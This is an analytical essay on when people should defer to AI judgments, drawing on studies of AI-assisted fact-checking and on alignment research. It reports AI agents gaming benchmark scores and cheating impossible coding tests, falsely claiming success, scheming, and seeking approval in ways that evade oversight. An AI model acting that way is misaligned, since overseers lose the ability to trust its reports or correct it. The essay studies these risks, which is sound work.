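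People rely more on an AI when either its stated or its observed accuracy is higher, according to evidence cited by Loconte and colleagues that includes a 2019 study by Yin and others. It is harder to determine how much weight people should still give the stated figure once they have seen some results.

A user might think there is a 50% chance that a detector is 89% accurate, as its seller claims, and a 50% chance that it is only 54% accurate. A correct verdict is about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true. An error is more than four times as likely if the claim is false, so a single error should lower her confidence in the claim from 50% to about 19%. She would then need three correct verdicts to bring it back above 50%. Reacting strongly to one mistake can therefore be rational. But even after the error, she should expect the detector to be right about 61% of the time, so abandoning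 it for her own judgment would be a mistake if she does no better than chance.

The lie-detection experiments gave people little chance to learn this way. Von Schenk and colleagues' judges saw only one statement each, and Bhattacharya and colleagues told participants only at the end whether one of their answers was right. Outside the lab, users may never find out who was lying, in which case the seller's accuracy figure could keep influencing them indefinitely.

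### Testing the claim of access alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of believing that an AI has access to the correct answer. The bogus pipeline experiments compared a machine said to have such access with no machine. Bhattacharya and colleagues varied what people knew about accuracy, and Loconte and colleagues varied actual and stated accuracy together. The radiologists who saw false AI ratings of mammograms had not been told that the AI had access to the diagnoses.

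Vodrahalli and colleagues came closest in a further experiment on dating paintings, where they described the same advice as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. Their analysis focused on which factors predicted whether people used the advice. For example, how confident the advice was no longer made a significant difference when people believed that the source was 95% accurate. But people who are told that a system is right 80% of the time learn only how often to believe it, not why, which they would learn if told that it had seen the records.

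An experiment could use statements about weekend plans that researchers had later checked. Every participant would judge a statement, see the same AI verdict and then have the chance to revise their judgement. One group would read that the AI had analysed only the wording, and another that it had also used records of what the author did. Both would read that the AI was 80% accurate. The second group would also read that some records were incomplete, because participants might otherwise wonder how an AI with access to the answer could be wrong one time in five.

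If people care only about how often the AI is right, the two groups should switch equally often. A higher rate in the second group would mean that the claim of access sways people apart from accuracy. Two more groups, who read that the verdict came from a person with or without the records, would show whether this effect is specific to machines or extends to anyone who claims to have seen the evidence. Some participants should receive no accuracy figure, because in ordinary life a claim of access probably persuades people mainly by making them assume high accuracy.

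To distinguish over-reliance from useful deference, researchers would have to give some participants a wrong AI verdict. If each participant judged one statement, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups, such as 45% against 55%, would take about 390 people in each group who initially disagreed with the AI. Researchers could then show some participants the correct answers over a series of statements to test whether the accuracy claim still influences them after they first see the AI make a mistake.

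## Human raters who check AI answers with AI help

A rater paid by an AI developer to check its model's factual claims can look them up, so she is better placed than someone using a lie detector. To save her effort, the developer may give her an AI assistant that searches the web and suggests a verdict. The assistant relies on search results of varying quality, which she can also read, and like her it isn't given the correct answer.

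### How much of the assistant's work to show

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an assistant's work raters should see. They ran the study at Google DeepMind with raters recruited online, who were not trained fact-checkers. Each rater judged single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. In an answer about green lakes, for example, a rater might judge whether phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. The researchers took the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer, so the ground truth was also a human judgment, though a careful one.

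The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence for and against each claim, and quoted the most useful passages. It then explained what the passages implied and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and kept the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that reached that verdict, and this share matched its accuracy fairly well.

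The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. The researchers used these sentences to compare different kinds of help because human judgment was most useful there.

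Each rater was assigned to one of ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. In a group called "debate", raters saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The table shows how often individual raters were right in five of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other published rates.

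| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Jain and colleagues counted it as over-reliance if raters with help did worse than unaided raters on sentences the assistant got wrong. They couldn't measure how often raters switched answers, because nobody answered before seeing the help. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts clearly over-relied on it, although the instructions and the display both warned that it could be misleading. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this, even though the score was low for every sentence in this set.

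Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled because the assistant was right on only about 60% of these sentences. If the effects were the same size on ordinary sentences, where the assistant is right 87.7% of the time, the help would raise accuracy by about 11 points. A developer who tested it only on ordinary sentences might conclude that it made people better at checking facts, even though the gain would come mostly from people agreeing with an assistant that is usually right.

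The quotations came closest to what a developer would want, because they helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A search that ends in a wrong verdict may still turn up a useful page. Debate and bare search results made so little difference that raters may have ignored them. The debate text was twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides. These raters could also look things up, unlike the judges in the debates over hidden stories.

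The evidence that verdicts with reasoning do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The overall benefit of quotations (*p* = 0.023) was the only significant result among nine comparisons with unaided raters, and one such result could easily arise by chance. The researchers then repeated part of the experiment with a bonus that doubled raters' hourly pay if they got 80% of their answers right. Quotations raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, which was not significant, while verdicts with reasoning still did harm despite the bonus (*p* < 0.001). Raters didn't seem to be using the assistant to save time, since they spent longer on each sentence with every form of help than without any.

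### Letting confidence decide who judges

Jain and colleagues also tested *hybridization*, in which either the AI or human raters judge each item instead of working on it together. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority vote otherwise. Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The size of this gain depends on the share of items that go to people, *s*, and on how accurate people (*h*) and the AI (*a*) are on those items:

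gain = *s*(*h* − *a*).

People judged 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on them, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. They would have been less accurate than the AI on the rest, but this didn't reduce the gain because they didn't judge those sentences. The person judging a sentence doesn't need to see the AI's verdict, so they don't have to decide whether to defer to it.

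The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the gain, so the gain is somewhat overstated. But the method also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds, and it worked again with new ratings of the same sentences.

In a further experiment, raters who saw the quotations judged the low-confidence sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Hybridization then reached 91.3%, two points higher than with the unaided raters from the first experiment. Many of the raters who saw the quotations had taken part before, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

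A later round of experiments suggests that the raters' inexperience explains much of the benefit they got from assistance. By then, unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Hybridization reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. On the low-confidence sentences, raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, were less accurate than unaided ones, at 70.0% against 74.1% (*p* = 0.004). Raters could join more than one of these experiments, so some of the unaided ones may have learned from the assistant earlier. Still, help that is useful to a novice may become useless or harmful to the same person within a few months, and a developer who tested it only once would not notice.

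### The AI's two best answers

Hybridization works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested hybridization on a much wider range of questions. Jain directed the project for SPAR, an AI safety research programme. Working with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, participants looked up facts, read long stories, answered expert-level science questions, and read transcripts to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

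On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of unaided participants was right 49.9% of the time. The best form of hybridization reached 69.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have gained 8.9 points over GPT-5-mini alone. GPT-5-mini's confidence was of little use in identifying those questions. On the transcripts it didn't help at all, because the model was as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

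The researchers then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, GPT-5-mini split the question into smaller ones and answered those where its confidence was high. The participant answered the rest, and GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows accuracy on the 122 test questions.

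| Help | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (*p* = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (*p* = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of over-reliance. They also report that participants adopted a suggestion in 61% of cases where the AI was wrong. Those who adopted one were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected it.

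This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the fact-checking study provides. When the AI was wrong, people with its suggestions did no worse than people without them, so there is no sign that the suggestions led people to abandon correct answers. The gain should also be larger when the AI is right, because the answer it favours is then correct. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the 12-point difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the gap between 22.0% and 28.9% could also be due to chance. A more cautious conclusion is that the suggestions helped people reach some of the answers the AI got right, without making them noticeably better at catching its mistakes.

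Splitting the question produced no such asymmetry, but it brought no significant gain in either group. It also changed what was being measured, since GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer. On average, only a fifth of the smaller questions went to a person. The method seemed to suit questions that require several separate facts, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, though on only 20 questions. It failed on all 17 of the transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions on subjects such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a participant who answered them all would have had no chance to report it.

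### Answering if you know, deferring if you don't

Some earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that participants did well partly by cross-examining the model. If so, people can supervise a system that knows more than they do.

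Gabriel Recchia and others reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On factual questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The researchers suggest that many participants simply answered if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. They found no such pattern in questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full and where prior knowledge would not have helped.

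The pattern doesn't prove that participants used this strategy, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, even if cross-examination was useful. But a short calculation shows that the strategy could produce the published result without any cross-examination.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and recognises which ones she knows. She defers on the other 70% to a model that is right with probability *q*. If the model's errors are independent of what she knows, the two of them are right with probability

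0.3 + 0.7*q*,

which is 0.3(1 − *q*) more than the model alone. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the team reaches 72%, a gain of 12 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it reaches 96.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. If the model knows everything that she knows, the gain is zero, however many questions it gets wrong elsewhere.

The fall from 12 points to 1.5 is not very worrying, because the rater removes 30% of the model's errors in both cases and her gain shrinks only because the better model makes fewer of them. The overlap between what she knows and what the model knows is a greater problem. Developers train models on a vast amount of human writing, so a stronger model is likely to know more of what an ordinary rater knows, and its remaining errors will be on questions where she can only defer.

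She also has to be right when she is sure. If only 90% of the answers she is sure of are correct, and the model is equally accurate on those questions and the rest, she still adds 9 points to the 60% model's accuracy but takes 1.5 points from the 95% model's, because she overrules it on questions where it is more accurate than she is. As models improve, a rater needs to be surer of her own answer before overruling the model's, and people in several of the earlier experiments were already too sure of theirs.

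The rater never judges the model's reasoning in this strategy. The strategy can make a team more accurate, but it gives no protection on questions the rater can't answer, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for.

### Talking to the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the strategy would be of little use. As the extended version of *Confirmation bias* describes, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on subjects few of them would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers taught them the cross-examination techniques that had seemed to work in 2022, and chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

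Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but always accepting the model's answer would have made them right 75% of the time. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%.

Participants did not defer blindly to the model. When its answer was wrong, they still ended up right in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had noticed a contradiction in the model's responses or had worked out the answer from them. These successes did not make up for the correct answers that participants rejected. The published figures imply that participants were wrong in about 18% of the cases where the model was right, and the model was right three times as often as it was wrong.

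Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation began. They moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. Their stated probabilities also matched the outcomes less closely. Reading both arguments seems to have made people less willing to follow the model without making them reliably better at deciding when to follow it.

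### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Most people who check a claim can consult sources other than the system that made it. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 hired freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave their initial view, read an answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; the actual figure was 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

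After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without doing any research. Domain experts later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. This may be because a model that can't identify its own error also can't suggest research that would reveal it.

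Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and again after their research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although the overall increase was smaller. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

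A rater can reasonably become more confident in an AI's answer when a search finds no objection to it, provided that searches find objections to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose searches find nothing against 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A rater who starts out 75% sure of the answer should then be 78% sure after an empty search. She can't tell when an answer is wrong, so becoming more confident in a wrong one isn't necessarily a mistake.

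But confidence in wrong answers should not rise on average. In the same example, the search finds an objection to one wrong answer in five, and her confidence in that answer should drop from 75% to 43%. In log odds, the measure the researchers used, the occasional large drop outweighs the many small rises. This holds however often searches find objections to right and wrong answers, so long as the two rates differ and she knows how informative her searches are. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up, which suggests that they read too much into finding nothing, or read what they found too favourably. The researchers call this confirmation bias. With only 12 wrong answers, the web may also have happened to be unhelpful or misleading on several of them.

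Both experiments used models that are now old and asked two-choice questions in fields where a beginner can't learn much in 20 minutes, so they don't show that people can never check an AI's work. But they do show that an oversight method should be compared with simply accepting the AI's own answer, which is harder to beat than the advice of an adviser forced to lie half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method using human judges had beaten that standard with a leading model.

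### Predicting how a team will do

A developer choosing between these arrangements could test each in a separate experiment, as Jain and colleagues did with their ten groups. Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, two of the economists behind the chest X-ray study, and Alexander Wolitzky describe a shortcut in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They start with an AI whose assessments are *calibrated*, so that of all the statements it calls 60% likely to be true, 60% are true. They show people these assessments and record how often people reach the right answer at each stated probability. They can then use this one set of measurements to predict how accurate the team would be under many different arrangements.

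Suppose an AI is 95% sure of its verdict on half of all statements and 60% sure on the other half. In an experiment, people who see its assessment are right 90% of the time on the first half, because they sometimes overrule it, and 72% of the time on the second. When the AI tells them that a statement is equally likely to be true or false, they are right 70% of the time.

| Arrangement | AI 95% sure | AI 60% sure | Overall |
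|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| People decide everything and see its assessment | 90% | 72% | 81% |
| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest and see its assessment | 95% | 72% | 83.5% |
| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest without its assessment | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The last row needs no new experiment. If the AI leans towards "true" and "false" equally often, hiding which way it leans leaves people with even odds, and the experiment has already measured their accuracy in that case. The method also doesn't require a theory of why people respond as they do, because the measured accuracy already includes any effect of people overrating themselves, distrusting the AI or no longer trying when it sounds sure.

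This approach assumes that people would respond to a 60% assessment the same way under every arrangement. That might be false if they became more careful or more discouraged once the AI handled all the easy cases. Predictions about hidden assessments also assume that people's evidence is related to the AI's assessment only through the truth. If the statements that confuse the AI also confuse people, people might do worse on them than the experiment with even odds suggests. Practice is also a problem, because Jain and colleagues' raters changed so much between rounds that the measurements would have been out of date.

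Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on an online fact-checking task. They found that people gave the AI's assessments too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The arrangement in the third row of the example worked best, but showing people the AI's assessment added almost nothing to the benefit of letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident. Jain and colleagues used a different approach and found a similar result, with hybridization helping in every round and the assistant not.

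### Keeping the judgments apart

If showing people an AI's verdict adds so little, a developer could withhold it and combine the human and AI judgments afterwards. Berger and colleagues argued for this in March 2026, proposing that their tiebreaker procedure replace AI advice.

When a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer settled each disagreement, the final answer was right about 62% of the time, based on a calculation from the published averages. That is about 10 percentage points better than when people saw the AI's advice and decided for themselves whether to switch, but it requires paying another person to judge the disputed cases.

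On these averages, however, the tiebreaker did no better than always siding with the AI. The procedure does add a human judgment that the AI has not influenced. Raters who see the AI's verdict first may agree with it because they checked it or merely because they went along with it. If they judge separately, their agreement is evidence that the verdict is right, though weaker evidence when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

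Separate judgments are useful only if people know something about the question without the AI's help, because no way of combining two wrong answers can produce a right one. Xu and colleagues included Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, in their tests. On these questions, the majority vote of unaided participants was right 12.5% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 19.3% of the time.

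## Relying on AI evaluators in alignment research, where few answers can be checked

Researchers could score the raters in the previous section because fact-checkers or examiners had already settled the answers, but much of alignment research has no such answers. A company deciding whether to release a new AI can run hundreds of tests on it, but someone must still judge whether the results are enough evidence that it is safe. One common proposal is to have AIs do most of this research, including much of the judging.

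*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might automate alignment research in stages. They first build AI agents that can run experiments and design tests, and confirm that these agents are not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help assess whether a slightly more capable generation is scheming. If the assessment is reassuring, the developers use the new agents to assess the generation after that. People do a smaller share of the research each time and eventually hand over the main responsibility for it. If they accept an assessment because the agents produced it, they are deferring on a question where a mistake could be catastrophic.

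### What a benchmark can score

Some alignment work gets quick, clear feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* describes the procedure. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, created the data and trained the target model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on benchmarks, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The agent could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours.

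In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one, so raising a result from 60% to 90% would score 75%. The agents' best methods scored between 26% and 96%, depending on the failure. For deception they scored 85%, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the humans had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it, while the agents tried many versions and kept the best. The paper states that this is not a direct comparison of scientific ability.

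Keeping the best of many attempts can also make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs of a method that does nothing will average nearly 4 points above the true score. A later check flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, including some in which agents had rerun a method to exploit this variation. The researchers therefore also tested the best methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and with Petri, a tool that tests a model in long adversarial conversations. The improvements mostly held up.

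A developer who doubts these results can run the benchmarks herself instead of deferring to the agent. She would still depend on the benchmarks being sound, and OpenAI's audits of coding tests showed that they may not be. She also can't use the scores to judge behaviour that no benchmark covers. In a further test, an agent trained an early version of Opus 4.8 until it had closed 65% of the gap on a combined measure of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. According to the paper, this finding "does not directly apply to overall alignment". The paper's title also limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of Anthropic's announcement does not.

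A high score in one setting may not carry over to others, as an earlier Anthropic experiment showed. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if the strong model reached its full ability. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. But the winning method scored only 0.47 when the agents' designers tried it on code, and it did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model.

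Research seems to be harder for agents when it has no single target. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* cites a study co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in which agents gave up promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. That study examined only two agent-written papers, and some of its design choices were subjective.

### Judgments without clear criteria

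Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, but people may still be good at judging it. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could define exactly what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment is systematically wrong, because agents trained on human approval will then tend to make the errors that people miss.

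Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. This would be easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human mistakes might not look for it.

Even if every paper is sound, people or agents can go wrong when they combine the evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its new AI is scheming, and then reads ten reassuring papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

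0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%,

or about 5%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 5%, though the case for safety would look twice as well supported. Agents could write those papers quickly, and because they share training data and methods, they may also share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

Human researchers make such errors too, and science has usually corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on correcting errors later, because a company that wrongly concludes an AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

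This argument is stronger for future systems than for present ones, because people can usually survive and study the mistakes of present ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on AIs weaker than people, but doubt that those methods will still work on stronger ones. They also cite evidence that current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in a similar evaluation GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Testers could count these cases because they knew that the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how often an agent oversells work that nobody can check.

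### A robot hand seen from one side

An evaluator with real access to what happened can still miss the fact that matters. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI learned to control a simulated robot hand. People watched videos of the hand and rewarded the AI when it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared from the camera's position to be holding it, so people rewarded the AI even though it had not grasped the ball.

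More judges watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake, and an AI judge would have had no better view. A second camera at the side could have shown what happened. It would not help an evaluator who sees everything but can't understand it. Lang and Forré treat this lack of competence as a separate cause of wrong feedback.

They propose a way to learn from the mistaken feedback. In simplified form, an evaluator's score is

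the sum, over all features, of (how far she believes the feature is present) × (how much she values it).

The behaviour's true value is calculated the same way, but from what is actually present instead of what she believes is present. If a grasp is worth 1 point to her and the video wrongly convinces her that she saw one, she gives 1 point to behaviour that deserves 0. A developer who knew what she believed could attribute the point to grasping, and train the AI to grasp the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

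The developer would need a good account of the human evaluator's beliefs, and sometimes even that would not be enough. If she always believes that grasping and lifting happen together, the developer can't tell from her scores which of them she values. The proposal is mostly theoretical so far.

Safety tests give a similarly partial view, because they record what a model does under test, while developers want to know what it will do elsewhere. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous AI to find out, so they measure proxies, such as its honesty on set questions. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The missing feedback came from the incidents themselves, after the models had acted. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no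 permitted solution.

### Greenblatt's conditions

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in 2026 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt considers when people should rely on AIs for judgments that are hard to check. He defines full deference as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. This goes further than accepting an AI's verdict, because people could no longer stop the AIs if they turned out to be hostile.

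His first condition is that the AIs are not scheming. He mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem, along with anything else that could make an AI behave differently under test, such as an attacker tampering with its training data. This is a large assumption, and he thinks ruling out scheming may be most of the difficulty in becoming confident about deference.

The AIs must also be good at the work and try to do it well, including on tasks that are confusing, open-ended and very hard to check. Greenblatt stresses that they need sound judgment where feedback is poor or absent. An AI can become an excellent programmer through trial and error, but it can't learn that way when to stop making AI more powerful. He also wants the AIs to keep letting people correct them and shut them down, and to remain reliable through the equivalent of years or decades of work.

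The first AIs need not be perfect, because each generation can improve on the last if they are good enough to make the next one more trustworthy. He suggests the judgment of top human experts as a reasonable target. He would defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, since stronger ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. He guesses that if deference started well, it would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over outside dangers. He offers no calculation for this figure, and says it is unclear how easily AIs could reach a state in which each generation improves the next.

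A common objection is that experts disagree deeply about AI safety, so matching their judgment can hardly be enough. Greenblatt replies that any plan relying on human researchers has the same problem, and that errors of judgment within the range of thoughtful experts would mostly slow the work. This is a fair defence of AIs compared with human researchers, but it helps less in deciding whether a particular AI has good judgment, because experts who disagree about the right answers will also disagree about that.

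People could meet the conditions in part. They might defer on experiments, where they can check samples of the work, but still decide strategy themselves. Greenblatt also thinks it could make sense to defer even to AIs that will probably fail, if the alternative is that a less careful company soon builds something more dangerous. So someone can choose to defer without good grounds to trust the AI.

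### From questions people can check to questions they can't

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer argues that people can train an AI to find answers they don't have. Graders with no strong opinions on a question, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, would reward the AI for weighing evidence well and identifying important uncertainties. Developers would then test whether the AI forecasts better than people, or can rediscover research from years missing from its training data. If it passes, Clymer thinks they should rely on it for harder questions too.

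This step assumes that whatever makes the AI right on the questions people can check also makes it right on the others. That might be true of an AI that earnestly tries to find the truth and is generally skilled at doing so. It would be false of an AI that tries to satisfy its graders, because that aim leads to the same answers as truth-seeking on checkable questions but need not on the others.

Suppose a company thinks its AI is equally likely to be truth-seeking or approval-seeking. A truth-seeking AI is right 90% of the time on all questions. An approval-seeking AI is right 90% of the time when graders can check its answers and 50% of the time when they can't. Both kinds would perform equally well on checkable questions, so the company should still consider them equally likely after ten such questions or 10,000. It should therefore expect its AI to be right on 70% of the uncheckable questions,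 the average of 90% and 50%.

The premise can also fail even if the AI is not trying to please people. Predicting next month's events and judging whether a safety argument is sound may need different skills, and companies have stronger commercial reasons to improve the skills they can measure. An AI may also recognise which work people can check. One critic of Clymer points out that developers would have to hide a great deal of knowledge from an AI to prevent this, perhaps so much that it could no longer help with research. Another critic fears "slop", which they describe as work that is wrong in ways that are hard to distinguish from good work.

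Clymer accepts that his method fails with an AI that seeks approval. He argues that an AI that mostly tries to do its job, as most people do, should be no worse than the human researchers it replaces, and that a group of such AIs could monitor one another for signs of change. The disagreement is largely about whether developers can establish that an AI is like this, and whether it would stay that way as its work became harder to follow.

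Greenblatt suggests a more informative test than a longer record. Researchers could train an AI under deliberately weak oversight, then examine its work with much better oversight. For example, graders could have an hour for each answer during training, and experts could later spend weeks on questions that those graders could not judge. The approval-seeking AI should do badly on these questions. With the accuracies in the example, the truth-seeking AI would be about 1,600 times as likely as the approval-seeking one to get 18 out of 20 right. Twenty such questions would therefore be much better evidence than thousands that both kinds of AI answer equally well.

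Bowkis and colleagues propose related experiments, using questions that are hard for a novice but easy for an expert, or research finished after the model's training data ends. All such tests rely on questions that someone can eventually answer. If accuracy stays steady as checking becomes harder, developers have some reason to expect it to continue, while a drop would be a warning. But an AI that recognises the tests could defeat them, and developers who keep adjusting their methods until an AI passes may only be training it to pass those tests.

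Scalable oversight could reduce the number of answers that people can't check by breaking a hard judgment into easier ones. Obfuscated arguments can defeat debate, and Bowkis and colleagues see another problem in combining the easier judgments. If those judgments share hidden assumptions, as the ten papers did, people can get each one right and still reach the wrong overall conclusion.

### Questions that are only slow to check

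Many of these questions can be answered by waiting, since forecasts come true or fail and plans succeed or collapse. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden considers how AIs might learn to forecast over different periods. They could practise predicting the next day's news almost without limit, with other AIs writing the questions and marking the answers. Forecasts of one to twelve months would give fewer results, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. For periods longer than a year, he expects no outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning by what had worked over shorter periods.

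Researchers could avoid some of the waiting by training an AI only on data from before a certain date and asking it about later events whose outcomes they already know. This is hard to do because old web pages often contain later edits that reveal what happened.

Delay is a greater problem for research projects. Greenblatt expects that in some fields people would need many months or years to check a project that would have taken them years to do. An AI working 50 times as fast as a person could do about four years' work in a month. If people waited until they had checked all of it, they would lose most of the advantage of using the AI, and by then they might be relying on a different AI.

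Waiting to see what happens is also a poor way to check an estimate of risk. Suppose one AI evaluator puts the chance that a new system will cause a disaster at 1%, and another puts it at 10%. The company releases the system and nothing happens. This outcome was 99% likely on the first estimate and 90% likely on the second, so it favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. If the company initially thought the two evaluators equally likely to be right, it would need about 25 safe releases, with the same two estimates each time, before the odds reached ten to one in favour of the first. If the second evaluator were right, the chance of 25 safe releases would be about 7%.

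Other questions never produce an outcome. If a company shelves a system because an AI evaluator judged it dangerous, nobody learns what the system would have done, just as nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Questions about concepts and values may have no outcome at all. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises the question of how to tell whether a conceptual explanation clarifies something or is merely satisfying, and gives the consciousness of digital minds as a case where a mistake could be extremely serious. Nobody has described an event that would settle whether an AI is conscious. Greenblatt would leave humans to make decisions that depend on long-term values, such as how people should govern the Earth.

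### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

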